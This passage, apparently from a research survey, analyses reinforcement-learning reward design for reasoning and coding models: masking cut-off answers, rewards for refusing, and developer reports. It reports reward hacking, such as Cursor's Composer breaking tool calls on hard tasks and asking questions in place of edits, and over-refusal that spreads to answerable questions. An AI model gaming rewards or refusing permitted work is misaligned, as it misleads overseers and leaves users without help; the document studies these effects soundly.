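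The strength of any penalty on long answers also depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens. The original version of GRPO gives each answer equal weight, so each token in a 20,000-token failure affects the update a tenth as much as a token in a 2,000-token failure. ByteDance's researchers found that this did too little to discourage long answers full of gibberish and repetition. They instead gave every token equal weight, as did Nvidia's researchers and He and colleagues. Under that rule, a penalised cut-off answer has a large effect on the update because it is among the longest in the batch.

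### Three treatments of an 8K limit

The comparison by He et al. is the most informative because it separates the two kinds of masking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the long answers of a much larger one. It made 16 attempts at each problem, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The runs differed only in how they treated cut-off answers.

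| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy over all answers | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Masked, zeros kept in the baseline | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Masked, left out of the baseline | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The last row matches the incentive derived earlier. The model looked better on the attempts it finished but solved fewer problems within the limit, a result He and colleagues call reward hacking.

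The accuracy of finished answers can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 60 of 100 answers finish and 42 of them are correct, which is 70%. The model then learns to finish 20 of the other 40, and 8 of those are correct. Now 80 answers finish and 50 are correct, so accuracy among finished answers has fallen to 62.5% while overall accuracy has risen from 42% to 50%. This can happen without the model getting worse at any problem, because the newly finished answers are less likely to be right.

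The released mathematics model was trained with a score of zero for answers cut off by the length limit. Most of the improvement over the first 100 steps came from a sharp fall in the number of cut-offs. Accuracy among finished answers dropped during those steps and then rose slightly.

He and colleagues also tested the models from the three-way comparison on AIME 2024 with a higher token limit. At 32K tokens, where answers rarely reach the limit, all three models had the same accuracy, but the one trained without masking used fewer tokens. One possible reason masking brought no gain is that it left fewer attempts to learn from. If 60% of the 16 attempts at a problem hit the limit, only about six contribute to the update.

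After the 8K stage, the released model's answers averaged about 5,400 tokens when it had 32K available, compared with 12,500 for the model it started from, with similar accuracy on AIME 2024. Many of the answers that hit the limit early in training may therefore have been sound but needlessly long. Scoring them zero punished correct reasoning, as ByteDance's researchers feared, but it also taught the model to reach similar accuracy with less than half as many tokens.

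This brevity did not seem to limit what the model could learn later. When the developers raised the limit from 8K to 16K, answer length and accuracy both began to rise immediately. This schedule and training at 16K from the start both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but starting at 8K took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 training steps. The developers left masking out of their final recipe.

Some developers now use the zero score to shorten answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to correct answers within a chosen length threshold and 0 to all others. The paper uses this rule because, with a suitable training objective, it can perform as well as more complicated length rewards.

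### From 8K to 32K

The three-way comparison used only one length limit in training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking against a negative reward over four stages of training a 7-billion-parameter model, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. Nvidia's researchers tested every version at 32K.

About 30% of answers exceeded the 8K limit at the start. Masking had a clear advantage at 8K, but it shrank at 16K, almost disappeared at 24K and reversed at 32K. The researchers retested the two versions from the 32K stage at 64K. LiveCodeBench, in the last two columns, is a set of programming problems.

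| Final stage of training | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalised | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |
| Masked | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |

The 1.2-point gaps in mathematics at 32K are only slightly larger than the sampling error for such a difference, which is about one point. They shrink to 0.6 and 0.3 points at 64K, which suggests that the masked model did worse partly because it reached the length limit more often. The limit can't explain the gap of about 3 points on the newer programming problems, which was just as large at 64K.

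Every stage after 8K started from the model trained with masking in the previous stage. The 32K result therefore shows the effect of adding a penalty after three stages of masking, when the model may have a lot of unnecessary text to cut. A model penalised from the beginning might gain less from a penalty at 32K.

Training with the tight 8K limit first improved the model's later performance. During the 8K stage, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4 to 44.6. The model then reached 56.7 in the 16K stage, while a version that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8. The researchers think the limit forced the model to compress a style of reasoning it had copied from a much larger model.

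### What the cut-off answers contained

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the cut-off answers themselves in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, the base model and one that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Masking helped substantially with a limit of 8K and much less with 20K.

Answers stuck in a loop were identified by searching backwards from the cut-off for repeated text. With the 20K limit, more of the cut-off answers were loops that would never have ended, while with the 8K limit, more were long but coherent reasoning. This supports the earlier explanation for why masking helps most at short limits.

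The earlier result on masking gives a rough rule for when each treatment is more accurate. Let s be the share of cut-off answers that would have been correct with more room, and M the success rate among finished answers. Scoring a cut-off zero undervalues it by s on average. Masking it and leaving it out of the baseline treats it as worth M, which is wrong by the difference between M and s. Masking is therefore closer to the truth when

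s > M/2.

Suppose M is 0.7. If half the answers cut off at 8K were sound, masking gives an error of 0.2 and a reward of zero gives an error of 0.5. If only a tenth of those cut off at 32K were sound, the errors are 0.6 for masking and 0.1 for a reward of zero. These shares are invented, but they show how masking can help at a short limit and do harm at a long one.

The rule assumes that a sound answer needs all its tokens, but this was evidently not true in the runs by He and colleagues, where the model could shorten its answers by more than half with little loss in performance. A zero reward undervalues a sound answer that is cut off at the limit, but it also usefully pushes the model to write shorter answers. This could explain why masking didn't help in their 8K experiment, though it did in the other two.

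The type of masking may also have mattered. ByteDance's researchers describe dropping the loss of cut-off answers, which sounds like the milder version that keeps their rewards in the baseline. In the Nvidia experiment, masked answers received no reward, which could describe either version. He and colleagues saw the share of cut-off answers rise only when they removed those answers from the baseline too, so "masking" may have different effects in different papers.

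Liu and colleagues also found that weaker models sometimes solved the problem and then kept writing aimlessly until they ran out of tokens. The automatic grader found the correct result and gave a reward of 1, so training on these attempts would teach a model that it needn't stop. In this case, masking withholds a reward for failing to stop. A designer who scores cut-offs as failures has to apply that rule before checking whether the text contains the right answer.

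### Avoidance or lack of pressure to be brief

A masked model may hit the limit more often because it has learned to keep writing when an attempt is going badly, or because training no longer discourages long responses. In the first case it should write at length mainly when it is failing, while in the second it should write more on all kinds of problems. Either could happen without the model intending to reach the limit. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used, for instance, asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and didn't mention a limit.

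The three runs by He and colleagues give some support to the idea that models learn to avoid finishing poor attempts. Both masked runs removed the direct penalty for a cut-off answer, but the share of cut-offs rose steadily only in the run that also left those answers out of the baseline, where the incentive to leave a poor attempt unfinished is strongest. In the other masked run, cut-off answers counted as zeros in the baseline, which added an incentive to finish and so to be brief. Leaving them out creates the incentive to avoid finishing poor attempts but also removes the remaining pressure for brevity, so either effect could explain the rise.

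The test at 32K rules out the most damaging kind of avoidance, in which the masked model learns never to finish problems that it could have solved. Such a model would have scored lower than the others even with four times the length limit. The test can't detect whether the model learned to abandon only attempts that would have failed anyway, because its score would then be the same as the others'.

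At least in mathematics, the Nvidia results better fit the explanation that the masked model had simply not learned to be brief. When the test limit doubled, it gained 2.2 points on each year's AIME, while the penalised model gained 1.6 and 1.3. At least part of the masked model's extra length was therefore reasoning that led to correct answers.

Loops would be the clearest sign of stalling, and Liu and colleagues measured them in the instruction-tuned model. The share of cut-off answers that were loops grew during training without masking, but fell and stayed low with masking. This counts against the idea that the model learned to get bad attempts masked by repeating itself. However, the number of loops could rise even as their share of cut-off answers falls. If 6 of 10 cut-off answers are loops at one point and 10 of 40 are loops later, the share falls from 60% to 25% while the number rises.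 The search for loops would also miss padding that doesn't repeat.

A rising cut-off rate can also have other causes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports on models trained with rewards from language-model graders. On legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end of training, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off. In one run on financial questions, the share had started at 9%. If a grader gives credit for the points an unfinished answer has made, a longer answer can earn more even when it breaks off mid-sentence.

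In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of 3,072 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and putting any final answer in the required box earned another 0.05, so a wrong boxed answer scored higher than an unfinished one. About a tenth of answers hit the limit at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low. They ran no masked version for comparison, so the result shows only that a small model can adapt to a tight limit under this reward.

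These experiments show that masking can remove a useful pressure to be brief. Learned avoidance remains a plausible explanation for the rising cut-offs in the run by He and colleagues, but their evidence doesn't distinguish it from simple long-windedness. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' coding run, in which cut-offs approached 100% under the same kind of masking.

A more direct test would save cut-off answers from the beginning and end of training, let the model that wrote each answer continue it, and grade the results. If the model is learning avoidance, a growing proportion of the cut-off answers to the same problem should be wrong or never finish. If it has only become wordier, many of the cut-off answers should finish and be correct.

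### Resuming the answer later

Some training systems avoid the choice between penalising and masking by pausing a long answer and continuing it after the next update. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes several versions. The training system for Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 model stores an unfinished answer and resumes it in a later training step, which made training practical with up to 128K tokens of context. APRIL starts more answers than it needs, stops once enough have finished, and carries the rest over.

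If each step allows 8,000 tokens, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes three steps and gets its reward at the end of the third. The 8,000-token limit no longer ends the episode, so the designer doesn't have to assign a value to reaching it. A sound answer can still earn the full reward, and a model can't avoid having a bad attempt scored by writing past the limit.

The main drawback of pausing an answer and resuming it later is that different versions of the model write different parts of it. The update is meant to improve the current policy, but an older policy wrote the beginning of the answer. A standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 would count 1.5 times as much. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a model for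 scientific work, combines pausing and resuming with a correction for this mismatch.

The mismatch could matter, because He and colleagues found that training on data from slightly older policies made their model's output lose variety sooner and generally lowered its test scores. They produced the mismatch by making several updates from each batch, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't measure the effect of resuming.

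*Thinking Seeds* (2026) reuses a model's past reasoning by cutting it short and having the model continue from there. The model makes a new start from an intermediate point rather than finishing a paused answer. With the reasoning cut to half its length, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for ordinary training.

Engineers adopted resuming unfinished answers mainly to save computing time, since a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. Resuming only postpones the incentive problem, because an answer stuck in a loop will eventually reach the overall limit, and the designer must then penalise it, mask it or grade what it contains. The survey also describes DARTS, a system that prunes roughly the longest 5% of attempts. If those attempts get no update, the model can again keep a bad attempt out of training, but only by making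 it longer than nearly all the others.

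## Experiments that reward an open refusal to answer

The mathematics models in the length-limit experiments could finish an answer or run out of tokens, but their rewards did not encourage them to say they didn't know. Other researchers have made refusal a separate answer with its own reward, so that a model that is unlikely to answer correctly doesn't have to guess or use up its tokens.

### Warnings without training

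The simplest version describes the scoring in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this on 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt stated these scores and told the model to maximize its expected score.

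On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. They almost never abstained on school mathematics either, where they got between 85% and 96% right. Even at 96% accuracy, a model that answers everything averages −3.04 points per question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, while refusing everything scores 0. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

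Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

### A price on errors

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the same scoring as a training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. With an error penalty of λ, the break-even chance of being correct is λ/(1 + λ), so penalties of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 require confidence of at least 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 95%.

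They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. For penalties of 1, 2 and 5, they report error rates below 2% and refusals on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. A caption in their appendix gives quite different rates for these runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. With a penalty of 20, the model refused every puzzle.

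Even with a penalty of 20, refusing every puzzle was not the best policy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered. When scored with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for refusing them all.

The likely cause is the treatment of unfinished answers. An answer that exceeded 4,096 tokens lost half the error penalty, and before training the model hit this limit on about 25% of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. Suppose that every easy answer that finished was correct. Trying an easy puzzle would then average

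0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5λ,

which is negative for any penalty above 6. At a penalty of 20 it is −1.75, so early in training the model does better to refuse even easy puzzles. The model trained with a penalty of 10 seems to have passed through such a phase. Its refusals on easy puzzles shot up to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while the model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered. A run without the length penalty would test this explanation, but Mohamadi and colleagues don't report one.

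They also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model, on hard competition mathematics, after a short warm-up that taught it the answer format.

| Error penalty λ | Break-even chance | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

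A penalty of 1 removes almost half the errors and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowers accuracy by 19 points and the error rate by 2.5 points, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

No single training penalty suits every use. When errors are not penalized in scoring, the model trained without a penalty averages 0.89 and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.64. When each error loses 10 points, the first model averages −0.20 and the second 0.39. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for the whole range of penalties by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. This model's refusal rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34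 points across the separately trained models.

Some refusals were also misplaced. Mohamadi and colleagues list three puzzles that the model trained without a penalty solved in at least 98% of attempts. The model trained with a penalty of 10 refused them in 69–78% of attempts, although a 98% success rate is well above the 91% needed to justify answering under that penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles when asked once, and 92.5% when asked up to 64 times until it answered. Many of its refusals therefore came from a bad start on a puzzle it could solve.

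### A price on refusals

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for refusing, r, between −0.95 and 0.3. The break-even chance of being correct is then (1 + r)/2. The table gives their results for two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model | Reward for refusing | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
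|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, 2 billion parameters | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Each question had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At a refusal reward of −0.5, refusing never scores higher than guessing, and neither model refused. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to 5 points. Granite's accuracy clearly collapsed between refusal rewards of −0.25 and 0. Qwen's declined gradually, and only the fall at 0.3 is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

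The models differed largely because they started with different accuracy. Granite began at 46.8%, so answering every question earned an average reward of −0.06, which is worse than refusing every question when each refusal earns 0. Qwen began at 67.5%, so answering every question earned an average of 0.35, which is better than refusing every question even when each refusal earns 0.3.

Refusing every question was also close to the best Granite could do. With a refusal reward of 0, it answered 21% of the questions, and about 71% of those answers were correct. If it had kept those answers when the reward rose to 0.3, it would have averaged about 0.32, hardly more than the 0.30 it got by refusing everything. Jha and colleagues conclude that refusal rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their table supports this for Qwen but not for Granite.

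### Refusals the model never tries

A reward can't reinforce behavior that never occurs in training. On open-ended mathematics, Granite refused only 0.03% of the time when the prompt allowed it, so with eight attempts per problem, a refusal would appear on about one problem in 400. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, Granite never refused, even though refusing a problem it couldn't solve would have scored 0.75 more than a wrong answer. Its accuracy rose to 66%.

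Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", so that it would produce some refusals for reinforcement learning to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of the mathematics problems correctly and 26% wrongly, and refused 39%. They report that this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with the untrained model, but accuracy was 31 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone.

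In another version, the model was first taught to refuse the questions it had previously got wrong. With a refusal reward of −0.25, this model refused 81% of the mathematics problems and received an average reward of −0.22. The version that never refused averaged 0.32 under the same scoring. Refusals taught in advance can evidently persist even when they score badly.

### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

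Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that models refused too often when a refusal earned a reward of 0 and an error a penalty of 1. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 34.9% correctly and refused 53.6%, while a version with no incentive to refuse answered 56.3% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B answered 11.9% correctly and refused 83%, compared with 37.0% correct without the incentive.

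Lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that the models refused too much, because under this reward refusing is the better choice when the chance of answering correctly is below 50%. A fairer test is whether another model scores higher on the same reward. A version of Llama trained with Gao and colleagues' method scored higher on all four of their factual and multiple-choice test sets. The gap was small on the type of question used in training (0.26 against 0.23) and larger on biomedical questions (0.48 against 0.35).

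They blame groups of attempts that contain only errors and refusals, which were common early in training. Refusals always have a positive advantage in such a group, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap between the two rewards has no effect. With six errors and two refusals, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error gets −0.58, whether the reward for refusing is 0 or −0.9. Lowering the refusal reward therefore doesn't weaken the push towards refusal in these groups.

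This would do little harm if the model learned to refuse only those questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how refusal can spread when a shared tendency to answer or refuse governs many questions. If the model answers with probability a, the reward's effect on that tendency is multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model refuses nearly every question, even those worth answering have almost no influence on the update.

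Many training systems penalise a model for drifting away from its original version, but this penalty may not prevent such a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that its effect is multiplied by the same factor as the reward's, so both fade together. The collapse also requires that answering everything scores worse on average than refusing everything. Within ten updates in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress. Their proofs cover simplified policies, and they acknowledge that an ordinary language model does not meet some of their assumptions.

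Group normalization also distorts the intended penalty. When seven of the eight responses in a group are refusals, the one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the error penalty. A designer who chose a penalty of 4.5 to require 82% confidence before answering would then, in effect, be training the model to require only 50%.

The average score for answering everything is easy to calculate before training, and it fits the results of the other experiments fairly well. Granite's refusals rose sharply once refusing everything scored higher than answering everything. On competition mathematics, a model that answers everything with 88.5% accuracy averages 0.31 at an error penalty of 5 and −0.26 at a penalty of 10. The refusal rate rose from 13% to 34% between those penalties.

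### Alternatives to a fixed price

Gao and colleagues' method makes the reward for refusing depend on the other attempts at the same question. A refusal earns 1 if no attempt in the group is correct and −1 if any attempt is. Suppose seven other attempts all give an answer and each has a chance p of being right. A refusal then averages 2(1 − p)^7 − 1 and an answer averages 2p − 1. These are equal when p is about 20%, compared with 50% if a refusal always earned 0. This threshold depends on the number of attempts, not on how much harm an error would do in real use.

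The threshold also shifts as the model changes. If all the other attempts are refusals, none of them is correct, so another refusal earns the full point. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues begin with a stage in which errors and refusals both earn zero reward on part of the data. After both stages, Llama correctly answered 42.7% of questions of the original type and refused 40.6%.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed reward for setting the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. Its own refusal reward falls from 1 for a question the model never solves to 0 at a 50% success rate and −1 for one it always solves. A straight line through these points is 1 − 2p, where p is the success rate. An answer earns 2p − 1 on average, so the two rewards are still equal at 50%. The change strengthens the incentive to refuse below the threshold and to answer above it, but does not move the threshold.

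Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and the reward combines correctness with a score for the reported confidence. One such score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one. Its average is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. The same model can then be used whatever the stakes, and it learns no habit of refusing that could spread. Che and colleagues report that their model answered more questions with better accuracy and calibration.

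Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite when errors carried a large penalty. On competition mathematics with an error penalty of 10, they trained one model to report its confidence and withheld any answer below the required 91%. This model gave 42.7% correct and 2.6% wrong answers, while a model trained directly on the penalty gave 62.9% correct and 2.8% wrong. Many of the first model's correct answers were withheld because their reported confidence was below 91%. With no penalty or a penalty of 1, the two methods performed about equally well.

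### Stopping partway through an answer

A model may begin well and then make a mistake, so the best time to refuse may be in the middle of an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds an abstention token to the model's vocabulary. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Producing the token ends the answer and earns a fixed reward between the two.

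Before each token, the rule compares the fixed reward for abstaining with the expected value of continuing, which in this setting is the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the reward for abstaining is 0.3 and the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.25 after a mistake, the model stops. A higher abstention reward makes it stop sooner and saves more computation.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimated chances are exact, this rule never does worse than always finishing or deciding before the first token whether to abstain. It can still stop too early, because it compares stopping now with continuing to the end and ignores the option of stopping later. Suppose a quarter of attempts at some point are about to find an approach with an 80% chance of success, while the rest are hopeless. The overall chance of success is 0.2, so the rule stops, for a reward of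 0.3. Waiting to see which kind of attempt it is would average 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.425.

The experiments left the language model unchanged and used a small network trained to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal activity. The threshold for abstaining was set to produce a chosen abstention rate. On olympiad problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

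These figures don't reflect a large loss of correct answers. For every 100 problems, Phi-3-mini answered 10 and got about 6 right, but it would have solved 16 if it had always finished. Neither model was trained on an abstention reward, so the method provides little evidence about what a model would learn from one and can't cause the runaway refusal seen in training.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

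A task may become impossible for an agent that uses software tools, for instance because every tool it needs is broken. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on simulated tool failures. In some episodes the agent could succeed by retrying, in others it had to switch tools, and in the rest it could not succeed and the correct action was to hand the case to a person.

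A completed task earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for every turn beyond 12, with a minimum of 0.3. An incomplete task earns 0.3 times the share of required actions that the agent carried out. Repeating the same call three times halves either reward, and a fourth repetition reduces it to zero. Without the partial credit, every attempt at a given task would have received the same reward in 38% of training tasks, and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

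Correctly handing over an impossible task earns no extra reward. An agent that has carried out three of five required actions gets a reward of 0.18 whether it hands over the case or keeps trying different calls until it reaches the 25-step limit. Chen and colleagues did not reward stopping because doing so might have encouraged agents to give up too soon. The risk was real, because a quarter of the episodes in the final phase of training were impossible. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would have averaged 0.25 if each correct handover earned a full point, while the untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed only about 20% of its test tasks under tool failures.

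The share of episodes that ended in a handover rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after training began to include impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the reward, and they say they haven't shown that the agent learned to abstain. The agent had instructions in its prompt to hand over a case only after retrying and trying the alternatives, and the later phases contained more cases that called for a handover.

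They do credit training with better recovery from failures. Without the additional guidance in the prompt, the trained agent completed 26.4% of unseen tasks under tool failures, compared with 20.1% for the original model. With the guidance, the trained agent completed 40.8% and the original model 36.9%. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much these gains vary between training runs.

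## What developers report from training agents on long tasks

Developers of coding agents have seen their models learn to avoid difficult work, both by spoiling an attempt and by asking the user a question instead of acting. Their systems are much larger than those in most of the experiments above, and some train on real users' requests. But their reports are often weaker evidence, because many describe a change noticed during training, with no second run for comparison.

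### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains a model, Composer, for that agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on live use. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

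Cursor's model Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, with a baseline of zero. Breaking the call is then better than attempting any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

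Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in training as negative examples. If a broken call scored −1 in the invented case, the break-even chance would fall to zero. Cursor doesn't disclose the score it uses, how common broken calls were before and after the fix, or whether it compared two runs that differed only in the fix.

Without those rates, it is hard to check Jackson and colleagues' claim that the model broke its calls deliberately. Hard tasks may need longer and more complicated calls, which a model would get wrong more often anyway. Discarding these examples also means that the model isn't corrected for its mistakes, so broken calls could stay common on hard tasks even if the model never learned to break them on purpose. The evidence would be better if broken calls became more common during training on tasks of constant difficulty, then less common after the fix.

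### Questions in place of edits

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depended on the edits it made. At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favoring questions even as the editing rate fell steeply.

A fixed reward for asking shouldn't make the editing rate keep falling. If edits keep the same scores and a question scores 0, the rate should level off once the model asks about every task below the 50% mark.

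Jackson and colleagues blame a "particular quirk" in the reward function, which they don't explain. It could be a baseline calculated only from responses that contain edits. Such a baseline would rise as the model dropped its riskiest edits, as in the three-track example.

Some measures of quality can improve while a model avoids work in this way. Suppose users make 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, or 80 edits in total. If the model replaces every risky edit with a question, users keep 72 of 80 edits. The share they keep rises from 80% to 90%, but they get eight fewer edits that they keep.

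Jackson and colleagues report that, in a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They don't say whether the first figure is a share of edits or of requests. The comparison tests live training as a whole, so it provides no evidence about either loophole.

Cursor's staff argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because people trying to get something done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. In this case, however, users' reactions didn't correct the reward. Staff noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilized. They publish a chart of the editing rate but neither the old reward formula nor the new one.

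Cursor's research team describes other penalties in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model loses reward for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team also monitors training for new habits and occasionally adds a reward to counter one. For example, the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times used only the terminal. These observations also lack a controlled comparison.

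Cursor's team also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Among equally correct attempts, that division would make even a tiny penalty of this kind count as much as a large one.

### What a malformed call should cost

Treating every malformed call as a failure can penalize an attempt that succeeds apart from one formatting mistake. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team addresses this in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large open models. In successful attempts, the team masks only the tokens of the malformed call, so the rest of the attempt still earns credit but the mistake does not. In failed attempts, the team penalizes the malformed call more than the other tokens.

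Suppose the failed attempts in a batch contain 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, and 100 of those tokens belong to malformed calls. If the rule doubles the penalty on those 100, it reduces the penalty on each of the other 900 to about 0.89, which keeps the total at 1,000. This adjustment prevents the extra penalties from making the model's output too random.

This kind of masking doesn't recreate Composer's loophole, because an agent can't avoid the penalty for a failure by making a malformed call, though it can lose the credit for a success that way.

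### Disagreement over masking in coding agents

Developers disagree about masking attempts that hit a limit. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a bug-fixing agent that the company and Agentica trained from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. Over 200 training steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, rose from 23% to 42%. The reward was 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The developers masked every attempt that reached the maximum context length, the step limit or 20 minutes of generation.

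The first of Together AI's two reasons for masking is that an agent can arrive at a correct patch by accident. It might fix the bug within ten steps and then change random files until it reaches the limit. If the tests still pass, a reward of 1 reinforces the random changes as well as the fix. The developers compared training with and without masking on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and report that masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

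This is a good argument against giving full reward for work the agent never submitted, but masking isn't the only way to withhold that reward. A score of zero would also withhold it, and would discourage the aimless steps. Together AI doesn't report a run with that rule.

The developers' second reason is that masking reduced excessive thinking at each step and encouraged the agent to spread its reasoning over more steps. They observed this in one run with masking, where responses became shorter while the number of steps rose. They don't show the same measurements without masking, so the training itself, rather than masking, could have caused the change.

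In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) warn against masking unfinished attempts without care. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, and its longest attempts were often stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding those attempts removes the negative examples of looping, so the agent doesn't learn to break out of loops and may fall into them more often.

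Golubev and colleagues add that discarding selected attempts biases the training data, because the remaining attempts no longer represent what the policy does. Both points agree with the earlier analysis of masking. But they report no comparison between masked and unmasked runs, so we can't tell from their work how much more often a masked agent would loop.

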